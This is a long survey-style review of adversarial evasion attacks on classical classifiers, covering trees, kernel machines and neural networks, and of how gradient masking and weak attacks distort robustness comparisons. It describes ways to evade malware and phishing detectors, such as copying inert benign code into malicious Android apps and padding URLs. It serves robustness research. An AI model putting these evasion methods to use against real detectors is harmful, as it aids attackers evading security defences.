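Most measurements of evasion effort are upper bounds, so a high figure can mean that the classifier is hard to fool or that the attack was bad at finding its errors. Comparisons between classifier families are especially vulnerable to this problem, because an attack that works well on one family may hardly work on another. Using the same attack on every classifier will make the family it suits least look the most robust.

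Many of these failures come from gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though nearby errors exist. Multiplying the scores that a neural network feeds into its softmax by 100 can cause it. If the scores for two classes are 2 and 1, the softmax gives the losing class a probability of 0.27, which changes noticeably when the input changes a little. With scores of 200 and 100, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is close to the smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The decision boundary hasn't moved, so the minimal perturbation is the same, but an attacker who follows the slope of that probability now finds that it is almost zero.

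### Tree ensembles

Rajhans and Khawarev attacked random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, with three black-box attacks. ZOO changes one feature at a time by a small amount and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is). Square Attack tries random changes, typically as large as the budget allows. HopSkipJump searches along the boundary using only the predicted labels. The table gives the Robustness Index under each attack.

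| Dataset | Classifier | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (device traffic) | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (device traffic) | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
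| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Under ZOO, XGBoost looks more robust than the forest on all four datasets. On the phishing addresses, XGBoost's index is almost equal to 0.981, its accuracy without attack. Under Square Attack, the forest looks more robust on every dataset except UNSW-NB15.

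ZOO fails because a tree's output is flat between thresholds. Suppose a tree compares a feature with 3 and the input's value is 2.8. Raising the value by 0.01 changes nothing, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero, even though raising it past 3 would lead to a different leaf. Square Attack with a budget of 0.3 can try 3.1 straight away. ZOO works somewhat better on forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to the smoothing effect of averaging many trees. The forests also had deeper trees, with up to 12 levels against 6 on the first two datasets, so there were probably more thresholds that a small change could cross.

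ZOO had more queries than Square Attack's 150, so a shortage of queries can't explain its failure. On the phishing addresses, XGBoost's index stayed the same when Rajhans and Khawarev raised ZOO's steps from 20 to 200, and when they estimated the slope for all the features instead of 12% of them. The extra queries returned no useful information, so the unchanged index doesn't show that ZOO had found the smallest change that would cause an error. On UNSW-NB15, using all the features lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

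Each figure in the table comes from a single run on 300 inputs, or 120 for HopSkipJump. The main finding has better support, because Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison with five random seeds. On each of the four datasets, the gap between XGBoost's indices under ZOO and Square Attack averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The Square Attack figures are still upper bounds on robustness, and 150 queries is a small number. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search could show how far these figures exceed the true robustness, but Rajhans and Khawarev did not run it.

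The choice of attack also affects whether a defence seems to work. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing examples altered by Square Attack, its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. A researcher who used only ZOO would have concluded that the defence did harm, while one who used only Square Attack might have overrated it, because the classifier had trained against that attack.

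Poor settings can weaken an attack even on the family of classifiers it was made for. Rajhans and Khawarev found that ten small gradient steps did less damage to a neural network than one large step. On UNSW-NB15, the index was 0.713 with the single step and 0.761 with ten steps of 0.01, but 0.679 with ten steps of 0.05. They attribute this to the way the attack cuts off steps that leave the permitted region. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so the attack could not make full use of budgets above 0.1, and the budgets went up to 0.3.

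### Kernel machines

Gradient descent can also fail on kernel machines, depending on the width of the kernel. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained support vector machines to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The similarity between two images at distance *t* was exp(−γ*t*²), so a larger γ means a narrower kernel. The attack had 30 steps to turn a 1 into an image the machine would classify as a 2.

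| γ | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.11 | 99.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |

At a distance of 4, the similarity is 0.45 when γ is 0.05 but only 0.0003 when γ is 0.5. A narrow kernel therefore makes the score almost flat in the gaps between training points, where the attack gets stuck.

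With more than two classes, the attack can also move in an unhelpful direction. Suppose a step lowers the leading class's score from 0.8 to 0.4 and the runner-up's from 0.6 to 0.2. The leading score has halved, but the runner-up still trails by 0.2. Han and Rubinstein's alternative attack instead lowers the ratio of the leading score to the runner-up's. It would avoid this step, which raises the ratio from 1.33 to 2.

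On machines that distinguish all ten digits, with γ at 0.5, gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of images and the ratio attack on 100%. Successful attacks of both kinds changed the images by about the same amount on average, so most of the apparent robustness came from the choice of attack. On digits from US envelopes, switching from gradient descent to the ratio attack raised the success rate from 38% to 71%. But on a related kind of neural network, the ratio attack succeeded 74% of the time, against 80% for gradient descent.

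Han and Rubinstein recommend a suitably narrow kernel as a defence against gradient descent, but their results on ten digits suggest that it may not withstand a better attack. The ratio attack can't test this on the two-class machines in the table, because each machine's two scores are always equal and opposite, so their ratio never changes.

Yadav and colleagues reported gradient masking in another relative of the kernel machine, the random-feature classifier. It approximates a kernel machine by applying thousands of randomly chosen wave functions to the input and training a linear classifier on the results. The version they tested approximates the Laplacian kernel, under which similarity falls exponentially with distance. They attacked it on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, using exact gradients and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by randomly moving every pixel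 up or down and comparing the loss with the loss after the opposite move.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, exact gradients | Accuracy, SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the waves' frequencies, a few of which are extremely high for this kernel. A one-feature example shows how that could mislead an attacker. The score *x* + 0.0001 × sin(100,000*x*) rises steadily apart from a tiny ripple, but its exact slope swings between −9 and 11. Estimating the slope from the scores at two points 0.002 apart gives a value between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the overall slope of 1. Estimating slopes from nearby points therefore works here, where exact gradients fail, although it fails on XGBoost.

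Yadav and colleagues conclude that their other kernel machines don't mask gradients, because SPSA did less damage to them than exact gradients did. This is only moderate evidence, because most of the SPSA attacks used 16 random directions per estimate on images with 784 pixels, and both attacks could miss the same errors. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces, but Han and Rubinstein's narrow Gaussian kernels were smooth too, and gradient descent still failed on them. The same doubt applies to Yadav and colleagues' main finding that kernel machines are harder to fool than neural networks.

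### Broken defences and AutoAttack

Researchers learned about gradient masking mostly from defences that failed. An early case was defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand white-box attackers, but none had a proof that it did. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defence itself.

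The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can weaken an attack that relies on gradients. It can include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. It can change the network or the input at random, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it can run a network repeatedly on its own output, which multiplies the gradients of the passes together. If each of ten passes shrinks the gradient to a tenth, the final gradient is 10⁻¹⁰ of the original. Athalye and colleagues developed attack techniques to overcome each of these defences.

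AutoAttack was introduced in 2020 in response to unreliable testing. Scionis and colleagues describe it as four attacks run in a fixed order, with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, and a third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need gradients, so it can expose some gradient masking.

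### Measuring the attacks themselves

A fixed set of attacks gives no indication of how close it comes to the true minimal perturbation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, explain how they scored the 102 attack implementations mentioned earlier, which cover 20 gradient-based attacks. They allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the network per image and recorded the smallest successful change. Taking the smallest change for each image across all the attacks gives an empirical best attack. An attack's optimality is then

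(*B* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*\*),

where *A* is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget for that attack, *A*\* is the area for the empirical best, and *B* is the area if accuracy never fell. If *B* is 0.9, *A*\* is 0.3 and *A* is 0.45, the attack scores 0.45 / 0.6 = 75%.

No attack reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each distance scored between 92.9% and 98.4%. DeepFool scored 41% under ℓ2 in one library and 32% in another, although its designers believed it came close to finding the smallest change that causes an error. The version that scored 41%, however, used only about a quarter of the passes it was allowed.

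Cinà and colleagues also examined why some versions of the same attack scored differently. The version of APGD that scored 26% instead of 90.9% restarted from five random points rather than one, and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, two other versions scored 97% and 39% under ℓ∞, possibly because the stronger one used a loss based on ratios of raw scores and the weaker one used a loss based on softmax probabilities.

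Scionis and colleagues built their combinations of attacks by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack raised average optimality the most per query. They used 17 networks to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them. With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The largest difference in accuracy at a standard budget was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. But at the usual ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average.

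Both studies define the best attack using only the attacks they tried, so a score near 100% doesn't rule out a much better one. All the attacks in both collections also need gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that their combinations don't faithfully evaluate classifiers that mask their gradients or have none. The combinations therefore improve comparisons between ordinary neural networks but are unsuitable for comparing networks with trees.

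### Checks on an attack's strength

One simple check is to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on that. If accuracy stays higher than guessing, the attack has failed. Cinà and colleagues found one attack that succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2 with no limit on the size of the change, which suggests a faulty implementation or incorrect use. The check needs care when the attacker cannot change some features, as in Zaro's traffic detectors, because accuracy may then stay high at any budget even if the attack is strong.

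An attack can pass this check and still give badly wrong results at small budgets, so a tester should also run black-box attacks, which don't use the classifier's gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack should never do worse. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box attacks succeeding when white-box attacks fail as a strong indication of obfuscated gradients.

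The absence of warning signs proves much less than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that five common signs of obfuscated gradients, often treated as a complete test, don't cover every case. They also argue that defences which add random noise to a network often appear robust because their gradients are obfuscated.

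The tester should also adapt the attack to the way the classifier works. This can mean running an exact search over thresholds for tree ensembles, following the ratio of scores for kernel machines, or averaging the gradient over many runs for a defence that uses randomness. Each new attack can only lower the upper bound, so it makes sense to keep the smallest successful change that any attack finds for each input.

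Finally, the tester can report a lower bound next to the strongest attack's result, since upper bounds alone can't establish a ranking. If the minimal perturbation is between 0.5 and 2.0 for one classifier and between 1.0 and 1.2 for another, either could be harder to fool. If the first classifier's lower bound rose to 1.3, it would certainly be the harder one to fool.

### Uniform or adapted attacks

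Uniform attacks are easier to repeat than adapted ones and leave less room for bias. An adapted attack depends on the tester's skill and time, and someone testing their own defence has little incentive to break it. Two teams may get different figures for the same classifier because one thought of a better attack. Adaptation can also distort a comparison if researchers have spent years attacking neural networks and only a few days attacking the alternative.

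But uniform attacks don't remove the influence of skill. Their designers made choices, usually for neural networks, that may not suit other families of classifier. ZOO was applied in the same way to forests and XGBoost, yet its results ranked them in the wrong order on the phishing addresses, if Square Attack's ranking is right. BAE Systems also ran uniform general searches on k-means and McPAD, which produced inflated counts for one and no usable count for the other.

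Adapted attacks are better for comparing families, provided that the tester also runs a common set of attacks on every classifier and reports both results. The common set makes the work repeatable, and the adapted attacks reduce the risk that a family looks robust only because nobody attacked it properly. The tester should also record how much time went into attacking each family. If the family that received the most work still takes the most effort to fool, a lack of work is unlikely to explain its lead. If the least studied family takes the most effort, a lack of work remains a possible explanation until someone finds a better attack or proves a lower bound.

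## Which families have proved harder to fool on the same data?

Researchers have attacked different classifier families on the same data since at least 2013, and the earliest of these comparisons shows how much a ranking can depend on the attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first appeared in 2013) attacked support vector machines and neural networks that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Removing content from a PDF wasn't feasible, so the attacker could only add objects, up to a fixed limit.

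The attack uses gradient descent, which can lead to a part of feature space with no training data, where the score is flat or unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore also tried a version that minimises

*g*(*x*) − λ × *p*(*x*),

where *g* is the classifier's score, *p* estimates how densely known harmless files lie around *x*, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 0 this is the plain attack. A larger λ makes the file resemble real harmless files, but the attacker may need more changes because the route to the boundary is less direct.

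According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, both versions of the attack fooled the support vector machines with as few as five changes, whether the boundary was flat or curved, even when the attacker had to train a substitute classifier. The plain version had little success against the neural networks, but the second version was highly successful when the attacker had full knowledge. Testing only the plain version would have made the networks look much harder to fool than they were.

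### Linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, studied how robust a family of classifiers can be, regardless of how its members are trained. They measured robustness as the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision.

For linear classifiers, the limit follows from the distance formula. Suppose two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors. All scores are then positive for the first class and negative for the second. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average inputs of the two classes, the average distance to the boundary is

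*w*·(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (2‖*w*‖) ≤ ½ ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖.

The offset *b* cancels out. The left side is half the distance between the two averages, measured along the direction of *w*, so it can't exceed half the full distance. For a classifier that makes some errors and has *b* = 0, the limit rises by 2*MR*, where *R* is the error rate and *M* is the largest length an input can have. If the average images of two classes are nearly the same, no accurate linear classifier can be robust.

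A quadratic classifier scores products of pairs of features. The limit on its robustness depends on how much the average products differ between the classes, and these can differ a lot even when the average inputs are close. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with four-pixel images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical ones slightly brighter. The best linear classifier and a quadratic classifier both classify every unaltered image correctly. The linear classifier can use only the brightness, and with a shift of 0.05 per pixel, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 fools it. The quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction, and fooling it takes an ℓ2 change of 0.71.

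They then trained support vector machines to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, and photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of cars. They scaled all images to length 1.

| Support vector machine | Digits: test error | Digits: average perturbation | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
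| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the more flexible classifiers were more accurate and harder to fool. On the photographs, all five were easy to fool, although the average distance to the nearest training image of the other class was 0.39. The theoretical limit on the robustness of quadratic classifiers on the photographs was 0.87, far above the measured 0.03. A high limit therefore allows for robustness, but ordinary training may not produce it.

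The narrow Gaussian kernel's lead may be overstated. Fawzi and colleagues measured distances to the boundary from training images, all of which this classifier got right, and new images may lie closer. They also used a gradient search, the kind of attack that later failed against Han and Rubinstein's narrow kernels.

### Four distances on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues compared more families and met more of the conditions for a fair test. They trained seven classifiers to tell the digits 2 and 6 apart, then measured minimal perturbations under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on 100 images that every model classified correctly. The two linear classifiers had a test error of 1.5%. The boosted trees, random forest, neural network, Gaussian support vector machine and convex polytope machine all had errors of 0.20% or 0.25%. (The convex polytope machine compares the highest score from one group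 of thirty linear classifiers with the highest from another.)

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four distances. The Gaussian support vector machine appeared to be the hardest, and the network and the polytope machine were about equal. Of the linear classifiers, the one trained to rely on few pixels was clearly easier to fool, because it put large weights on those pixels.

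The figures for the network and the support vector machine are upper bounds, so better attacks could lower them. The other distances are exact, so a weak attack can't explain why the trees had smaller distances than the linear classifiers and the polytope machine. Trees probably did badly because their predictions depend only on which side of each threshold a pixel falls, and ordinary training doesn't reward leaving a gap between the pixel values and the threshold.

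Training on altered images then changed the ranking. In each of 1,000 rounds of boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues added a copy of every training image, with at most 28 pixels changed, to the training set. The trees hardened this way took more effort to fool than the support vector machine under ℓ0, but less effort than the original trees under the other three distances. The drop under those three distances is well established, because even the upper bounds for the hardened trees are below the exact distances for the original trees. The advantage over the support vector machine is less certain because it rests on a comparison of two upper bounds.

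### Kernel machines and neural networks in 2026

Yadav and colleagues made the broadest comparison of kernel machines with neural networks. Their kernel machines, which used either the Gaussian or the Laplacian kernel, included support vector machines, kernel ridge regression (which fits the labels by least squares) and kernel logistic regression (which fits class probabilities). The neural networks were a fully connected network and two convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image: the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet.

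For every family, they chose each model's settings by its accuracy on unaltered images. They then ran two white-box attacks and reported the lower accuracy. One attack took 100 gradient steps, and the other was a gradient attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the 100-step attack, when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 or 20/255 of its range.

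| Classifier | Fashion-MNIST: no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST: no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
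| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, every kernel machine in the table lost accuracy more slowly than both networks. Laplacian ridge regression and LeNet make the fairest comparison because they were almost equally accurate without an attack. At 8/255 the kernel machine still classified 66.3% of images correctly and LeNet 26.9%.

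On KMNIST, the order depends on the budget. WideResNet leads at 8/255, and LeNet is slightly ahead of all four kernel machines. At 20/255 the three Laplacian machines lead, but the Gaussian support vector machine is still behind LeNet. These results don't fit Yadav and colleagues' statement that both kinds of kernel support vector machine outperform LeNet.

Gaussian kernel logistic regression gave the most striking result, keeping 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST under changes of up to 40/255. LeNet kept 4.1% after ordinary training and 28.0% after adversarial training, which uses attacked images. A fully connected network with adversarial training kept 20.1%. But the two adversarially trained networks had trained against changes of only up to 16/255, far smaller than those in the test.

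Yadav and colleagues also used their image-by-image ratios to check whether the lead came from only a few images. Each ratio divides kernel logistic regression's minimal perturbation by another model's. On the 388 Fashion-MNIST images, the median ratio was above 1, even when the other model was an adversarially trained network. The median was nearly 2 on 423 KMNIST images and above 1 on 479 images from QMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Kernel logistic regression therefore led on more than half of the images in each set. However, both perturbations are upper bounds, so a weak attack on kernel logistic regression would make the ratio too high.

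### How secure is the kernel machines' lead?

Part of the lead comes from giving up ordinary accuracy. Gaussian logistic regression classified 87.0% of unattacked Fashion-MNIST images correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. On QMNIST the figures were 97.5%, 98.9% and 99.5%. Lower accuracy can't explain the whole difference, though, because Laplacian ridge regression had a large lead over LeNet on Fashion-MNIST with almost the same accuracy.

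A more serious doubt concerns the attacks, which researchers developed mainly for neural networks. Yadav and colleagues tested Gaussian logistic regression with kernel widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, or γ values of 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.03 in Han and Rubinstein's notation. Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack already failed on most images at γ = 0.125, and three of the four kernels are at least that narrow. However, the two studies used different data and attacks, and an attack that takes fixed-size steps may work better where scores are flat.

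On Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, did less damage to Gaussian logistic regression than the white-box attack did. The detailed results don't include this check for KMNIST, where the classifier had its most striking result. Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack would be a more demanding test, because it fooled narrow-kernel machines that gradient descent mostly failed to fool.

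The kernel machines' lead is also smaller on harder images. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes against frogs. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by at most about 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 and more robust under ℓ∞.

On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the best model was a recursive feature machine. This is a kernel machine that repeatedly learns which combinations of pixels matter and adjusts its measure of similarity to match. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the adjustment raised ordinary accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, however, accuracy was 21.3% with the adjustment and 34.4% without it.

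### Tabular data

In tabular data, each row is an input and each column a feature, and many changes to a row would make it impossible. Yadav and colleagues therefore used CaFA, an attack that learns the rules a valid row must satisfy and adjusts altered rows to fit them. They compared a fully connected network, kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine on three datasets. The table gives accuracy after the attack at the smallest and largest of three attack budgets.

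| Dataset | Budget | Network | Ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Phishing websites | 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank marketing | 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Bank marketing | 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult (census records) | 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| Adult (census records) | 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

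Each classifier is the hardest to fool on one dataset. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the phishing and bank data, but on each of these datasets, one of the two kernel machines does worse than the network at the smallest budget.

The figures also cover different rows for different classifiers, because they exclude altered rows that break the rules. On the bank data, ridge regression's accuracy rose from 89.7% without an attack to 91.9% after the first stage of the attack at the largest budget. An attack shouldn't improve accuracy, so the rise probably comes from the change in which rows are included.

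Retraining can nearly close a large gap in robustness between tree ensembles. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing addresses, adding altered examples equal to a quarter of the training set. Its Robustness Index under Square Attack rose from less than half of the random forest's to almost the same level. On UNSW-NB15, the same treatment raised XGBoost's index by only 0.075 under Square Attack, but also by 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump, so training against one attack gave some protection against the other two.

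Recent studies have also tested tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables. These models classify a new row by comparing it with labelled example rows supplied with it, without retraining. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, along with several other tabular models. The foundation models were generally more accurate without an attack but easier to fool than the best of the others. Among the other models, STG was the most robust overall and TabNet the least, and both are neural networks.

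*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with XGBoost. In each trial, the two models receive 2,000 labelled rows as examples, and XGBoost trains on the same rows. When the attacker flips labels or plants a backdoor, XGBoost still trains on the clean rows, so it serves only as a control. The evasion results are directly comparable because all three models have clean labelled rows and the attacker changes only the row to be classified. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compares TabICL with XGBoost, on 24 datasets, but it mainly tests corrupted training data and transformed features, so it is weak evidence about evasion.

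### Differences between families and within them

No ranking of whole families holds across all these studies. Tree ensembles have the clearest record of weakness, because Kantchelian and colleagues found them easiest to fool under all four distances, with exact figures. But the attacker in that study could change every pixel. Zaro's tree ensembles held up well when the attacker could change only about half of the features. Zaro didn't attack other families under the same limits, so the traffic results don't show whether trees would rank last there too.

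Kernel machines were harder to fool than ordinarily trained networks on several sets of simple images, especially at large budgets. Their advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, and on the Adult data the networks were harder to fool. Yadav and colleagues leave the comparison of kernel machines with boosted trees on tabular data to future work.

Differences between families are larger than differences within them on some datasets but not on others. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, the four kernel machines in the table above kept 50.7% to 73.0%, while the two networks kept at most 26.9%. The ranges overlap on KMNIST at 20/255, where the kernel machines kept 49.5% to 69.5% and the networks kept 30.7% to 57.6%.

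The largest difference within a family is among machines that share the Gaussian kernel. On KMNIST at 40/255, logistic regression kept 73.4% and ridge regression 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues give 16.2% for the support vector machine in their main text but 3.9% in their detailed results, slightly below LeNet's 4.1%. Whichever is right, changing the training method for the same kernel changed the result by more than 50 percentage points, while Gaussian ridge regression and LeNet differed by only about 8.

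Gerlach and colleagues found that deeper random forests tended to be fooled by smaller perturbations on the larger or more complex datasets, while the number of trees made little difference once there were enough of them. They also compared several training methods for trees, using one perturbation size per dataset, chosen so that attacks on an ordinary forest would succeed about 10% of the time. Two kinds of forest that account for an attacker when choosing each threshold gave the best accuracy under attack relative to training time.

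Fawzi and colleagues compared convolutional networks, stopping training early where necessary to keep ordinary accuracy roughly equal. Adding a second layer made the networks clearly harder to fool, a third layer added little, and the number of filters per layer had almost no effect.

A network's robustness also depends on how it was trained. Under ℓ2, adversarially trained networks were about as robust as Yadav and colleagues' Laplacian ridge regression, which had no such training. A comparison limited to ordinary training would therefore favour kernel machines, but the result could change if each family used its best known defence. Adversarial training also made Gaussian logistic regression the most robust model in the per-image tests, but this training took about 24 hours on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 12 minutes for LeNet.

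Yadav and colleagues tested many more kinds of kernel machine than of neural network. Adding a model can widen a family's range but can't narrow it, so their kernel machines may look more varied than their networks partly because the study includes more of them.

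## Does measured effort match what a real attack costs?

Most of the comparisons so far let the attacker set each feature to any value within a budget. This is realistic for images, where each feature is a pixel and an attacker can change any pixel, but less realistic for programs, network traffic and payments. To change one feature of a malicious program, an attacker has to edit the program without breaking it, and the edit may change other features too.

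### From numbers to working programs

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space from the problem space, which contains the real objects. Software turns each object into features, but usually nobody can run that step backwards. An attacker may know which feature values would fool the classifier and still be unable to build a program that has them. A real attack has to satisfy four constraints:

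- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain edits. Adding code to a program is often safe, for example, while removing code may break it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do its job, so malware must still do its harm.
- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive steps such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

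Meeting these constraints also changes features the attacker did not mean to change. If the attacker wants to change the features *x* by δ, the finished object has features *x* + δ + η, where η is the side effects. For example, adding one function call to an app may also require valid parameters and imported code. These additions can raise or lower the classifier's score.

Changing one feature can also change another, and this can reverse which of two classifiers measures as easier to fool. Suppose a phishing address has 30 characters, 20 of them in the hostname, the part that identifies the site. Filter A stops flagging the address when the hostname reaches 26 characters, and filter B when the whole address reaches 38. If the attacker could change each feature separately, A would take a change of 6 and B a change of 8. But a longer hostname also lengthens the address, so both features change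 by 6 and the ℓ1 change for A is 12. The change for B is still 8, because the attacker can add characters outside the hostname. B is therefore easier to fool by ℓ1 distance, although the attacker types fewer characters to get past A.

### An experiment on Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two detectors of malicious Android apps. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine that checks an app for features such as particular permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features. The simulated attacker knew both detectors fully and copied pieces of working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, but kept the copied code from running.

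The attack succeeded against both detectors on every app that the code-analysis tool could process without crashing. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required more feature changes, but the altered apps had much the same overall statistics as those made to evade DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by distance in feature space overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. One piece of copied code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the work involved.

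Hardening also made the classifier miss more unmodified malware. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN missed 622 and Sec-SVM, the hardened version, missed 1,844. Some of that difference may come from the thresholds, because the counts don't come with matching false-alarm rates.

### Do constraints change the ranking?

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested five neural network designs on five tabular datasets. Their attack, CAA, combines gradient steps with a genetic search and is designed to keep every altered row valid. In a valid phishing row, for example, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address. On the phishing data, the five networks classified between 92.5% and 94.4% of inputs correctly without an attack, and between 8.9% and 58.0% under attack.

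With ordinary training, a network's robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to its robustness to attacks that followed them, so a designer who tested only with attacks that ignored the rules could have picked the wrong network. When Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with extra synthetic data, the two measures were correlated for three of the five network designs.

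Simonetto and colleagues also report that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness. Rules can't make an attacker's task easier, so the overestimate probably comes from the scoring. TabularBench counts an invalid row as a failed attack, so an attack that ignores the rules wastes many of its attempts and the networks look robust.

On a malware dataset with 24,222 features, Simonetto and colleagues let the attack move each file by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. Every network kept at least 92% accuracy, and the researchers call these classifiers completely robust. Pierazzi and colleagues set no limit on distance and evaded both Android detectors every time. The two studies used different data and classifiers, but a small distance limit may well exclude changes that real attackers could make with little effort.

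TabularBench includes no tree ensembles or support vector machines, so its results can't show whether measured effort matches the effort of a real attack for whole families of classifier. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* later used the same attack because it came with datasets and ready-made constraints.

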